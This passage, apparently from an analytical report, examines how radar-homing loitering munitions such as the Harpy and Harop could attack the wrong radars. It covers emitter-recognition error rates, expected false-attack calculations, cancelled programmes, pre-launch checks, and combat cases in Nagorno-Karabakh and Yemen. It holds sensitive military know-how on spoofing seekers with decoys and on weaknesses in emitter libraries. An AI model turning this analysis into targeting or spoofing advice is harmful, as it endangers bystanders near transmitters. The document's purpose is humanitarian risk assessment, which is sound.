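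Human analysts rely on much more than the signal to identify a radar. Radar intelligence analysts labelled thousands of real signals intercepted by satellite for *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition* (Zuo, Ren and Li, 2026). They used the frequency, pulse width and pulse interval, along with a database of known radars, the platforms that carry them and records of where they were deployed. At least two analysts examined each recording, and the team discarded any that they could not label with confidence. A Harpy has the signal features but, instead of deployment records, only the planners' belief that any matching radar in the area is a target. It can decline to attack in a doubtful case, but it cannot have an analyst check its identification.

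Zuo and colleagues' software matched the analysts' labels for radar type about 98 per cent of the time for one set of ship radars, 95 per cent for land radars and 87 per cent for another set of ship radars. These are good results, but the software would probably do worse in the field because the test did not include the most ambiguous recordings.

Most of the confusion was between radars in the same frequency band. In the hardest set, one of the most difficult pairs to tell apart was a radar and its improved version, which had very similar frequencies and intervals. This matters if an enemy operates the improved version and a neutral neighbour still has the original.

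### Where false matches come from

A weapon can correctly match a radar to an entry in its target library and still attack the wrong target. Russia and Ukraine both entered the 2022 war with versions of the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. When both sides operate the same radar model, its library entry matches both sides' radars, however good the seeker is. Only the area and time limits can then keep the weapon away from friendly units. Forces have fired other radar-homing missiles at friendly radars by mistake.

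A receiver might in principle tell two radars of the same model apart by small flaws in their transmitters, a technique called specific emitter identification. White, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BladeSEI* with 12 radio transmitters from a single batch, which sent radar-like pulses across a chamber that absorbs echoes. When the signal was about 300 times stronger than the noise, the best classifier scored above 0.98 out of 1. When the signal was ten times stronger, it scored 0.71 on one kind of pulse and 0.57 on the other. When signal and noise were equally strong, every classifier performed close to guessing.

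White and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on recordings from one receiver channel in one session. They also recorded the transmitters the next day, but have not yet reported whether the fingerprints still work on those recordings. A weapon would need fingerprints that still work from one day to the next, and a recording of every radar it should spare, so this is not yet a practical way to distinguish friend from enemy.

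Civil radars present a different difficulty because their signals can resemble those of the target radars. Airport radars track nearby aircraft at around 2.8 gigahertz, and many ships navigate with radars at around 3 or 9.4 gigahertz. Long-range air-traffic radars often work at around 1.3 gigahertz. Published figures put the original Harpy seeker's coverage at 2 to 18 gigahertz and the Harpy NG's at 0.8 to 18, so the newer weapon can receive long-range air-traffic radars that the original could not.

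Harpy can receive a civil radar's signal without matching it to a target, and pulse width, pulse interval and scan pattern should exclude many civil radars. The risk to civil radars is an inference from the frequencies and physics they share with military radars, not from a record of Harpy attacks. This inference doesn't address whether an attacker may lawfully target a radar that serves both civil and military users.

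A defender could use decoys to exploit the library. *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition* describes digital radio frequency memory, hardware that can accurately copy a radar's signal. Its documented use is in jamming, where the copies appear on a radar as echoes from nonexistent aircraft. Similar hardware could plausibly drive a decoy that transmits like a missile radar. A decoy in an empty field would waste an expensive weapon without harming anyone, but one beside a village would bring down a 15-kilogram warhead near people the attacker did not know were there.

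Some radars have no single signature to store. *Semi-Supervised Radar Work Mode Recognition Based on Contrastive Learning* describes multifunction radars whose programmable settings produce many modes, each with its own combination of frequency, pulse width and interval. White and colleagues add that software-defined radars can change these features from one pulse to the next, and that one such radar could potentially imitate several others at once. As a result, a weapon fails to recognise its target. Widening the library's ranges or adding entries, the obvious remedy, puts bystanders at risk because either change makes the weapon accept more signals from other sources.

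There is good evidence that libraries go out of date. Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) describes how American F-35 fighters deployed to eastern Europe in early 2022 collected signals from Russian air defences. The wing's commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, said one jet failed to identify an SA-20, NATO's name for a version of the S-300, although he and intelligence staff knew what it was. He thought the radar might have been in a war reserve mode, a way of operating that a force keeps hidden in peacetime. The jet flagged the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft.

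The F-35 failed to recognise a real target. A false match could occur if, for example, a civil radar newer than the library happened to fit one of its entries. Fixing the F-35's file also depended on people who already knew the right answer and had time to make the change. A Harpy crew can make such a correction before launch, but no published account describes one during flight.

### Error rates on unfamiliar signals

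Accuracy figures for radar recognition often leave out unfamiliar signals. Zuo and colleagues tested the software only on types of signal it had been trained to recognise. Qu and colleagues warn that such software may assign an unfamiliar signal to the most similar type it was trained on. High accuracy on known radars is therefore little evidence that the software will avoid false matches with unfamiliar ones. Scholl (2025), in *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, classified 50 radars with 97 per cent accuracy, but needed additional techniques to detect radars missing from the training data.

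Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a more relevant test in *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*. Their software recognised about 92 per cent of signals from known radars, but it also accepted about 12 per cent of signals from unknown radars as known. The experiment used only three individual radars, a small sample of those a weapon might meet.

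Experiments on other transmitters give broadly similar results:

- Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Detection Method of Novel Class for Radiation Source Individuals*, detected more than 94 per cent of signals from unfamiliar aircraft transponders, which leaves up to 6 per cent undetected.
- In *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), the method that was best at rejecting counterfeit satellite signals still accepted 14 per cent of them.
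- In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), software set to accept 90 per cent of known radio devices also accepted between 5 and 16 per cent of unknown ones.

None of these percentages is an estimate for the Harpy. Most of the experiments try to identify individual transmitters, which is harder than identifying a type of radar. Many transmitters in a real search area would also differ so much from the target that a simple frequency check would exclude them. An average false-match probability of 1 per cent across all transmitters in the area is therefore plausible, though it would be optimistic for those that closely resemble the target.

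### Combining the three limits

A simple formula shows how the limits on area, time and target type work together:

expected false attacks ≈ density × area × (1 − e^(−λT)) × false-match probability

Density is the number of non-target transmitters per square kilometre, λ is the average number of times each switches on per hour, and *T* is the search time in hours. The term in brackets is the probability that a transmitter switches on at least once during the search, assuming it does so at random times. Kish and colleagues also scatter false targets at random, but their munition looks for objects that are always visible, so their model does not need this term.

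All the values in the following illustration are assumptions. There are 2 non-target transmitters per 1,000 square kilometres. The search area is a square 20 kilometres on each side, or 400 square kilometres, so it contains 0.8 transmitters on average. Each transmits on average once every five hours. The probability that it transmits during a search is 33 per cent if the search lasts two hours and 83 per cent if it lasts nine. The table gives the expected number of false attacks for three false-match probabilities.

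| Assumed false-match probability | 2-hour search | 9-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0026 | 0.0067 |
| 12%, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| 100%, if every non-target is the same model as a target | 0.26 | 0.67 |

At 1 per cent, there is one false attack in about 380 two-hour missions or 150 nine-hour missions. In the last row, the library cannot separate the transmitters that planners want to hit from those they want to spare, and even a two-hour search of a fairly small box produces a false attack in about one mission in four.

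The expected number of false attacks is proportional to the area, so if planners enlarge the box to 53 kilometres across to allow for navigation drift, the expected number over nine hours in the 1 per cent case rises from 0.0067 to 0.047.

Limiting the search time helps with radars that are silent at launch and might come on later, but not with those that transmit all day, as many air-traffic radars do. If all the transmitters in the box transmitted all day, the figure would be 0.008 for both search times. Planners can at least find such radars beforehand and draw the area to avoid them.

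The formula also counts only one chance of a false match per transmitter. That is reasonable if the error comes from a bad library entry, because the same radar will match or fail to match every time. If the error comes from noise, each new transmission is another chance of a false match, and the nine-hour figure in the 1 per cent case rises to 0.014.

The formula also leaves out real targets. Jacques points out in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* that a munition is lost whenever it attacks. A Harpy that attacks a real target in its first hour cannot attack anything else in the next eight. The danger to others is therefore greatest when planners wrongly expected enemy radars in the area, because the weapon then spends its whole flight among other people's transmitters.

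### Why 54 weapons can make the same mistake

Defense Update reports that the 54 weapons in a full battery operate without overlapping. If each searched its own 400-square-kilometre box for nine hours under the 1 per cent assumption, the expected number of false attacks would be 54 × 0.0067, or 0.36. If the errors were independent, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of at least one false attack and almost no chance of ten.

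But a crew hunting one enemy's radars has little reason to load different libraries into different weapons. Suppose instead that the 1 per cent is the chance that the shared library contains a bad entry that matches every non-target transmitter in the region. In 99 operations out of 100, there are no false attacks. In the other, every weapon that has an active non-target transmitter in its box and has not already found a real target attacks that transmitter, which on average would mean about 26 of the 54.

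Real errors would fall between these cases, because noise affects each seeker differently while a bad entry affects all of them. A decoy signal that fools one weapon will probably fool the rest.

The usual preparations might not expose the fault. If the simulator that tests each seeker before launch imitates a target radar, it can show that the weapon recognises what it should attack, but the crew would have to play it the signals of local airports, ships and friendly units to show that it ignores everything else. The crew could also launch a few weapons first and see what they hit before sending the other 50, but this would warn the defenders.

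### Camera confirmation on the Mini Harpy

The Mini Harpy's camera does not depend on the emitter library. The radar seeker points it at a transmitter for an operator to check, and the picture might show a ship, an airport terminal or a crowd beside the radar. Janes quotes IAI as promising that operators can stop an attack at any stage. IAI's *MINI HARPY Anti-Radiation & Electro-Optic Loitering Munition* (2025) also lists the ability to abort and attack again, so an unsure operator could break off the attack and look again.

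If operators rejected nine out of ten false matches, the nine-hour result would fall from 0.0067 to 0.00067. In the example of 54 weapons with a bad library entry, false attacks would fall from about 26 to three or four. This rejection rate is an assumption and may be too high, since an operator who has just been told that the signal comes from a missile radar may be inclined to see one.

The operator also cannot tell from the camera image who owns a radar when both sides use the same model. At the brochure's speed of 200 knots, or about 100 metres a second, a weapon that begins its attack 3 kilometres away gives the operator about 30 seconds before impact. Cloud or smoke can block the camera's view without affecting the radar seeker. IAI advertises missions in bad weather but does not say whether the operator would still get a usable picture.

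The buyer can choose not to have an operator confirm targets. IAI's web page lists a "man in the loop" or "fully autonomous operation as an option". The brochure says there is an operator "to avoid collateral damage", but also advertises automatic search and engagement of targets "of all types".

The camera was probably added for other reasons besides avoiding mistakes. Defense Update's account of the original Harpy mentions proposals for later systems that could identify targets visually and attack them after they had stopped transmitting. A camera lets such a weapon hit more radars, even if nobody uses it to avoid hitting the wrong ones. If a radar transmits for only a few seconds, an operator who pauses to study the picture may lose the chance to attack.

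Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025 IAI's Mini Harpy loitering munition reappears* (2025) reports that IAI has announced several export agreements for long-range loitering munitions since 2023, including one with Estonia. The announcements included pictures of the Harop and the Mini Harpy but did not disclose the exact variants or quantities. Even a confirmed Mini Harpy sale would not show whether the customer planned to require operator approval for attacks on radars.

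## What development trials and cancelled programmes show

No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published a count of how often the seeker on a radar-hunting loitering munition targets radars it should ignore. A proper trial of the target-class limit would involve flying the seeker past such radars to measure this false-match rate, which could then replace the 1 per cent assumed in the examples above. Most of the public record comes from cancelled programmes, one set of German trials and manufacturers' announcements, and it mainly concerns whether the weapons worked at all.

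### The Drone Anti-Radar

In the early 1980s the United States and West Germany began developing an expendable drone to attack air-defence radars. The aircraft maker Dornier did the German work, under the name Drone Anti-Radar (DAR). The design was close to the Harpy's, with a delta wing, a propeller and a truck launcher that carried 18 drones. The crew would load the target radars' characteristics before launch, and the drone could fly for up to three hours.

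Germany ended the project in 1994, partly because Dornier never produced a workable seeker and partly because the Soviet Union, whose radars the drone was meant to attack, no longer existed. Published accounts do not give the number of flights or an error rate, so it is unclear whether the seeker missed real radars, matched the wrong ones or failed in some simpler way. The project shows that the target-class limit was hard to build in the 1980s, but it does not show how well a finished one would have worked.

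The DAR gives a rare view of the navigation equipment in such a weapon. Dornier's design had a GPS receiver, fibre-optic gyroscopes, air-data sensors and a magnetometer, which serves as a compass. Under GPS jamming, it would probably have navigated by airspeed and compass. The wind error of 10 kilometres an hour assumed earlier would then have put it 30 kilometres out of position after a three-hour flight.

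Contrary to some accounts, Israel can't have built the original Harpy from DAR papers bought after the cancellation. The US Secretary of Defense had already ordered an evaluation of the Israeli weapon in 1988, according to *Defense Acquisition Programs* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

### Tacit Rainbow

The best-documented programme is the American AGM-136 Tacit Rainbow, a jet-powered missile about 2.5 metres long that bombers or fighters would launch. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Acquisition of the Tacit Rainbow Anti-Radiation Missile System* (1991) says the missile was meant to fly to a designated position, loiter, search for preprogrammed emitters and attack them. According to FAS's *AGM-136 Tacit Rainbow*, if a radar went silent, the missile could wait and attack again while its fuel lasted. It would therefore have relied on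 much the same limits on area, time and target type as the Harpy.

The Air Force gave Northrop the development contract in 1981 and expected the work to take less than two years, but the first air launch did not come until July 1984. A year later, scientists at China Lake, the US Navy's weapons laboratory, recommended ending the contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Paisley Halted Experts’ Attempt to Kill Missile* (1988) reported problems with the missile's seeker and turning ability, and said a senior Navy official had overruled the scientists. The newspaper relied heavily on people who sided with the laboratory, but other accounts also describe a troubled programme. *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow* attributes the cost overruns up to 1987 mainly to the seeker's software.

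Test results stayed mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Missile Delayed 9 Months* quoted an Air Force spokesman as saying that a company test on 2 March 1988 "went fine", but also reported that poor workmanship had delayed the programme. Another missile failed in a test that spring. By 1989 Northrop's own trials had included one completely successful flight, and GAO reported that the Air Force took this as proof that the basic design was feasible.

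In March 1989 the Air Force began a series of 25 test shots. The results of the first eight would determine whether Northrop could move to a phase that included building 90 more test missiles, and the results of the full series would determine whether limited production could begin. The Air Force had fired three by the end of May. FAS counts more than 30 launches over the whole programme but doesn't give results for each. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) found that the missile had proved unreliable in testing and that the Air Force had never flown the version it meant to produce.

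"Unreliable" could mean that an engine stopped, a seeker missed its radar or a seeker chose the wrong radar. Only the last would be a failure of the target-class limit. Northrop may not always have known which had happened. In October 1990 the government's contracting officer formally warned the company about its "history of failure to conduct adequate failure analysis". Without adequate analysis, a false match can be mistaken for a hardware fault such as a loose connector.

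According to the Inspector General's audit, the seeker's software had passed its qualification and reliability tests. The mission computer's software began test flights in June 1990, attached to an aircraft. The mission-planning system, which B-52 crews would use to program the missile before launch, was a year late and still unfinished.

A crew would have used that planning system to set the limits. This means the programme ended before the Air Force could test whether ordinary crews, using the intended equipment, entered the right area and targets. Crew mistakes could matter as much as seeker errors, and a perfect seeker would not correct them.

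The seeker software's pass is also limited evidence, since it shows only that the software met its specification. The Air Force had begun an upgrade in 1987 because the missile's specifications did not satisfy the operational requirement.

### Why the Pentagon cancelled it

GAO dates Tacit Rainbow's cancellation to December 1990. FAS and the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow* give 1991 and cite budget reasons. Both dates could be right if the Secretary of Defense decided in December and the cancellation took effect through the next budget.

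Cost was clearly a large part of the reason for the missile's cancellation. Navy sources told the Los Angeles Times that the price of one missile had risen from $30,000 to $300,000. During 1988 the estimated cost of the air-launched programme rose by $650 million, and the largest single increase, $532 million, came from changes such as seeker enhancements. The Navy withdrew in April 1989. Better test results might still have saved the missile, so the budget explanation is compatible with GAO's criticism.

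None of these sources mentions a false match, or concern about attacking the wrong radar, as a reason for the cancellation. Tacit Rainbow is therefore poor evidence that limits set at launch fail, though it suggests that a well-funded programme can run for a long time without testing them.

Even less evidence survives from two ground-launched alternatives. The National Museum of the USAF's *Boeing YCGM-121B Seek Spinner* reports "promising results" from years of testing but gives no figures, and attributes Seek Spinner's cancellation to cost and the availability of other systems. The other was the Harpy, which IAI wanted the US Air Force to test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *IAI Urging U.S. Air Force to Test Radar Tracking Drone*. The article described the weapon as already in production. American officials objected that aircraft could not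 launch it and that it did not fit the Army's launcher.

The evaluation ordered in 1988 could have been the closest thing to an independent trial of the Harpy, but no result appears to be public.

### The German Harop trials

*Unmanned Reconnaissance and Target Engagement Combined in WABEP Demonstrator Flight* (DefenceTalk, September 2011) reports that the German company Rheinmetall and IAI had finished a set of trials with the Harop. The system, WABEP, paired the Harop with the KZO, a German reconnaissance drone. The KZO would find a target and send its position, and the Harop would attack the target.

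Rheinmetall's *Unmanned reconnaissance and target engagement combined* describes how the companies put the KZO's sensors and radio relay in a twin-engine light aircraft, which detected landmarks, buildings and both stationary and moving targets. A shared computer passed the data to the Harop, which used it to fly to the target. Staff at both ground stations verified the target before anyone gave final authorisation. Rheinmetall does not say how many flights there were or whether a Harop hit anything.

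These trials tested data links and an operator-approved attack. They did not test whether limits on area, time or target type could work without an operator. The targets did not need to transmit. The weapon could have attacked a wrong target only if the checks at both stations failed.

It is uncertain whether Germany bought the system. FlightGlobal referred to Harops that Germany had "ordered from IAI", and Defence IQ's *Germany Buys Harop Loitering Munition* announced a German Army purchase. But Rheinmetall still described WABEP as a future system, with a demonstration for the German armed forces under way. The order may have covered only weapons for the trials. None of these accounts mentions a Harop entering regular German service.

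### Manufacturers' demonstrations

IAI has also demonstrated the Harop. According to Airforce Technology, one demonstration covered observation, flight altitude, loitering, manoeuvring and the destruction of a target, and followed several other successful exercises within two months. Levy said the results reflected the weapon's "reliability and quality". The report does not give the number of attempts. In its Harpy brochure, IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat", also without figures.

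Companies have little reason to announce failures. If a weapon failed in two of ten demonstrations and its maker publicised only the successes, the public would read about eight successes and no failures. Tacit Rainbow's troubles are known largely because government auditors could demand the records and had no commercial interest in the weapon.

Even an honest account of every test shot would provide little evidence about false matches. Test ranges are usually remote, and the staff know about most of the transmitters on them and can keep other people's radars away from a live weapon. If the target is the only radar transmitting, a seeker that had no library and attacked anything that transmitted would hit it just as well as a selective one.

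*US Air Force, Raytheon test advanced electronic warfare weapon* (James, 2015) describes a harder test, in which an F-16 fired an upgraded HARM missile at an emitter outside a preset exclusion zone while a similar emitter transmitted inside it. The Air Force and Raytheon, the manufacturer, counted the flight as a success. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Upgraded HARM Hits Target in Test Shot* may describe the same shot. Citing a Raytheon announcement, it reports that the missile ignored a decoy emitter and destroyed its target on a range in Utah.

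This was a real test of an area limit. Testing a Harpy the same way, with one matching radar inside the permitted box and one outside, would show whether it checks a target's position before it dives. But the test was a single publicised shot, and a HARM reaches its target quickly, so it did not measure how well the limit holds after hours of navigation drift.

### The check before launch

The radar-simulator check is a small test of each Harpy before it flies, and Defense Update also describes periodic built-in tests while the weapon is in its canister. Main explains in *Pre-flight Functionality Check to Enhance Mission Efficacy of Precision Guided Munitions* that checks of this kind give a go or no-go result based on one or two vital parameters. They can reveal, for example, that a laser-guided bomb is not locking on properly.

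For a Harpy, the simulator should detect a dead receiver or a damaged antenna, and also a missing library entry if the crew plays the target radar's signal. These faults would mostly make the weapon miss its target, so the check mainly protects the mission.

A seeker can pass the check despite a fault that causes false matches. Suppose it reads every frequency 0.06 gigahertz too high and uses the made-up library entry from earlier, which accepts frequencies from 3.00 to 3.10 gigahertz. A simulated target at 3.02 gigahertz reads as 3.08 and passes. In flight, a civil radar at 2.95 gigahertz reads as 3.01 and also matches. As with a bad library entry, only a signal that the seeker should reject, such as the one at 2.95 gigahertz, would expose the fault. Defense Update does not say whether crews run such a test.

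The simulator also can't test the area limit, because the weapon has not yet flown. It doesn't test the time limit either, although a separate electronic test could confirm that the clock runs and that the crew has entered any cut-off time correctly.

### How many clean trials would be enough

If a seeker wrongly matches a non-target radar with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the upper 95 per cent bound, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with seeing no errors. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

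With 30 error-free encounters, the rule gives an upper bound of 10 per cent on the error rate, and the exact bound is 9.5 per cent. A seeker that was wrong 9 per cent of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making no errors in 30 encounters. The table gives exact bounds and, for comparison, the sizes of some real test series.

| Encounters without an error | Upper 95% bound | Comparison |
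|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | The HARM exclusion-zone shot |
| 8 | 31% | Tacit Rainbow shots before the first decision |
| 25 | 11% | Tacit Rainbow's full planned series |
| 30 | 9.5% | Roughly all Tacit Rainbow launches |
| 300 | 1% | Enough to support the 1 per cent assumed earlier |

The comparisons are generous because they assume that every missile met one radar it should have ignored and did ignore it. A shot on a range with no such radar does not count towards *n*, even if it hits the target. After thirty hits on thirty lone targets, the false-match rate could still be anywhere between zero and 100 per cent.

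Under the earlier assumptions about the search box and its transmitters, a 1 per cent rate means one false attack in about 150 nine-hour missions, while a 9.5 per cent rate means one in about 16.

Firing 300 Tacit Rainbow missiles would have cost $90 million at the reported price, but a force can test a seeker without firing any. The Air Force also tested Tacit Rainbow's seeker on a crewed aircraft, with what it called positive results. An aircraft could carry a Harpy seeker past airports, ports and friendly radar units and record each signal the seeker would have attacked. If each flight passed 20 different non-target radars, 15 flights over different areas would supply 300 encounters.

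Those encounters would have to involve different radars, since testers would learn little more from 300 passes over one airport than from a single pass. The radars should also resemble those in the region where the force expects to fight, and testers would have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever the library changed.

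## Combat use in Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Iran

Combat could in principle test the limits on area, time and target type better than any trial, because a war zone has unplanned transmitters that a test range lacks. But outsiders who see a destroyed radar can rarely tell whether the weapon selected it under authorisation given at launch or an operator approved the attack. They also seldom learn what else was transmitting nearby, or how many other weapons hit nothing.

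### Autonomous attack or operator approval

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) write that it "remains unclear" whether forces have fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode, citing a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). But the ICRC (2021) lists "loitering weapons with autonomous modes used against radars and possibly vehicles" among autonomous weapons already in use. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also counts radars among the targets of autonomous weapons in current practice. Neither ICRC passage names a weapon, a country or a strike, and "in use" may mean only that armed forces own the weapons.

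The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) describes the Harpy as selecting and attacking radars by itself, and the Harop as able to attack either autonomously or by remote control. It cites IAI's product pages for both descriptions, so they are evidence of what IAI advertised, not of what happened in any war.

It is unclear whether anyone has fired the standard Harpy in combat. If it has ever hit a radar in a war, it almost certainly did so under launch-time authorisation, because it has no camera and an operator would have no picture to check before approving an attack. For weapons that carry a camera, the mode of authorisation is an open question, since the hardware's capabilities do not show which mode was used. Watts and Bode point out that outsiders do not know the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may attack.

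In its October 2025 brochure for the Harop, IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat", and it uses nearly the same words in its Harpy brochure. IAI gives no number of launches, hits or misses, and does not define success. If success means that the weapon reached the object its operator chose and exploded, a hit on a decoy would count.

### The bus in April 2016

The first suspected combat use of a loitering munition was in April 2016, during four days of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region within Azerbaijan's recognised borders that Armenian forces then controlled. On 4 April a journalist from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Armenian service filmed a drone there that military observers thought was probably a Harop, according to Massis Post. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016) describes the video, in which the aircraft dives behind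 a hill and a loud explosion follows. Armenian spokesmen said the drone hit a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven of them.

The Armenian account of the bus attack changed. In Armenpress' *Azerbaijan shells the bus of Sisian volunteers* (2016), published on 4 April, the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Artsrun Hovhannisyan, blamed artillery and counted five victims. In ANCA's *Azeris Attack Bus Carrying Combat Volunteers, Killing 7* (2016), dated the same day, he blamed a rocket fired from a drone. That would rule out a Harop, which is itself the munition and fires no rockets. The next day the Karabakh government's press secretary still described shelling, according to ARKA's *Karabakh army never fires at civilian targets* (2016).

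A Harop strike on the bus is plausible, but the public evidence does not establish it. The rising death toll is normal for early reports, and officials may have learned the cause only after someone examined the wreck. But the video does not show the bus, so only the ministry's statement links the two. The ministry's other claims from those days are hard to confirm. Armenia said it had shot down ten Azerbaijani drones, but *Karabakh*, a 2016 analysis, found photographs or video of only two.

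Bode and Watts add that outsiders cannot judge how much control a person had over the strike. This does not matter for the target-class limit, because a bus sends out nothing that an emitter library could match. If a Harop did hit the bus, either an operator picked it out on the camera or software recognised its shape, and neither would have tested a limit based on radar signals. The strike would be relevant to that limit only if the weapon had been diving at a radar beside the road, and none of these accounts mentions one.

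### Air defences in the 2020 war

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions on a much larger scale in the 44-day war of autumn 2020. Bode and Watts report that it first aimed them mainly at radars and missile launchers, and later at artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. An operator who chooses targets through a camera needs only a new order to make such a change.

Many reports from the war do not identify the weapon. Besides the Harop, Azerbaijan had the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K, two smaller Israeli loitering munitions with cameras, and Bode and Watts warn that any of the three could have carried out some of the strikes. Several accounts name both the Harop and an air-defence target. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), in *Strike Me Please*, describe attacks on decoys, and Middle East Eye quoted an official in March 2021 on how Azerbaijan lured radars into transmitting. *The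 Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, singles out a strike on an S-300 site. Some of these accounts may describe the same events.

| Target | Source | Was it transmitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Two decoy Osa launchers near Papravend, 30 September | Mitzer and Oliemans | Probably not |
| A 36D6 search radar serving an S-300 battery, October | Online video cited by Bode and Watts | Unclear |
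| S-300 systems lured by remotely flown biplanes | Official quoted by Middle East Eye | Yes, by the official's account |
| S-300 site at Shuskakend | RUSI | Unclear |

The most informative case involves two Armenian decoys. They were convincing copies of the Osa, a Soviet-designed missile launch vehicle that carries its own radar. Armenia had placed them behind earth walls at a base that also held real Osas, and a Harop destroyed each decoy. Mitzer and Oliemans write that the decoys tricked Azerbaijan's drone operators. They do not say whether the decoys transmitted anything, but they suggest adding heat sources to future ones, so these were probably simple visual models.

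They also describe Armenian Osa bases as holding seven or eight launch vehicles with their radars on. A seeker that homed on radar signals would have had several real targets nearby there, and no signal from the model to home on. The two hits therefore suggest that these Harops were using their cameras, which fits IAI's description of the weapon.

If so, operators twice approved an attack on the wrong object. The mistake harmed no bystanders, since the decoys stood on a military base, but it shows that operators checking a camera image can also be fooled. A model radar that emits no signal can fool an operator but should not fool a radar seeker. The seeker can be fooled by a transmitter on a bare mast, which would look odd on camera. A weapon that needed both a matching signal and an operator's approval would therefore be harder to fool than one that needed either alone.

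These cases do not provide enough information to calculate an error rate. Armenia lost at least 16 real Osas to attacks during the war, but another drone, the Bayraktar TB2, helped destroy them, and Azerbaijan has not published how many Harops it launched. RUSI notes that the Azerbaijani defence ministry released much of the strike footage. Like a manufacturer, the ministry had little reason to show misses.

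The video of the 36D6 can show whether the radar's antenna was turning, but not whether the radar was transmitting or what was guiding the weapon.

The account of the lured radars comes closer to a test of a radar seeker. Azerbaijani engineers fitted remote-control kits to old Antonov An-2 biplanes, which cost no more than $100,000 each, so that they could fly without pilots. The official told Middle East Eye that the biplanes looked like military drones on radar, so the S-300 crews switched on their systems, which Harops then hit. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* also mentions the biplanes, but only as a reported tactic. Bode and Watts quote the analyst Joël Postma, who writes that the Harop itself picked up the radar signal.

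If Postma is right, at least some Harops carried a radar seeker, contrary to IAI's brochure. But the same tactic would work with a camera. Other receivers could locate the radar when it came on, and an operator could send a Harop already circling nearby to look for it. An S-300 battery is large and needs several minutes to pack up, so it would probably still be there. The official's account is therefore evidence that the radars were transmitting, but not that the Harops homed in on the transmissions. Harop wreckage containing radar-seeker antennas would be better evidence of homing, as would a Harop that abandoned its dive when a radar went silent.

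A force that can lure an enemy radar into switching on at a chosen time can also set a shorter time limit, because the weapon does not need to search for nine hours. Under the earlier assumptions, a non-target transmitter has an 83 per cent chance of coming on during a nine-hour search but only a 9.5 per cent chance during a half-hour one. The shorter search would cut the expected number of false attacks to about a ninth.

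Even if radar-homing Harops destroyed every lured S-300, the false-match rate would still be unknown, because none of these accounts records which other radars were transmitting within the seeker's range.

### Syria and Iran

The evidence on Syria is much less specific. *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (Bode, 2023) lists Syria among the conflicts where forces have used loitering munitions, but this does not show that the weapons were Israeli, let alone Harpies. Bode and Watts write that Russia reportedly tested its KUB-BLA loitering munition in Syria between 2015 and 2018.

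Distance makes the Harpy a more plausible weapon against targets in Syria than in Iran. Damascus is about 60 kilometres from Israeli-held territory on the Golan Heights, well inside the 200-kilometre range that IAI gives. Iran's nearest border is roughly 1,000 kilometres from Israel. The Harpy NG, which averages 120 kilometres an hour and can fly for nine hours, would take more than eight hours to get there and have about 40 minutes left to search. A force attacking Iranian radars with Harpys would have to launch them from much closer.

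A long flight would also extend the risk to countries outside the war. A weapon that failed on the way from Israel to Iran could come down in Jordan, Syria or Iraq. Bode and Watts cite a count of three SkyStrikers that crashed and were captured in the 2020 war, so such failures are a real possibility. Those crashes are weak evidence about how well an area limit works, because the cause of each crash and the intended target are unknown.

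The general references to loitering munitions cited above do not establish whether Israel has used Harpys over Syria or Iran. A photograph of a wrecked radar from Israel's wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 would be weak evidence of a Harpy attack, since Israel can also destroy radars with crewed aircraft, missiles and operator-guided drones. Wreckage of a weapon with a radar seeker and no camera would probably mean that nobody had approved the individual target. To judge whether the weapon had kept within its limits, investigators would still need its search area, permitted hours and radar library. The May 2025 strikes between India and Pakistan are better documented in public sources.

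### Houthi drones and Patriot radars

Yemen's Houthi movement has attacked radars by a much simpler method. Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) reports that the Houthis crashed small drones, called Qasef-1s, into the radars of the Saudi-led coalition's Patriot air-defence batteries. Without its radar, a Patriot battery cannot defend against the missiles that follow. The Houthis claimed to have built the drone themselves, but the investigators concluded from its design, serial numbers and gyroscopes that it came from Iran.

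Officers and confidential sources in the United Arab Emirates, which was fighting the Houthis, say the Houthis programmed the drones with the batteries' satellite-navigation coordinates, which they took from public sources. The hardware is consistent with this account. The investigators examined seven of the drones and took at least one apart, and The National's *Iran smuggling kamikaze drones to Yemen's Houthi rebels* reports that the drones carried no cameras or video sensors. One of the investigators told IranWire that a separate engine had come from an attack on a Patriot radar. There is no count of how many drones reached their targets.

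A drone guided by coordinates hits whatever is at the chosen place when it arrives, while a weapon guided by a signature may attack any source of that type of signal within reach. Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body for rebels* points out that Patriot batteries are visible in satellite images, which makes coordinate guidance a cheap alternative to a weapon like the Harop. The table shows how each method would respond to changes after launch.

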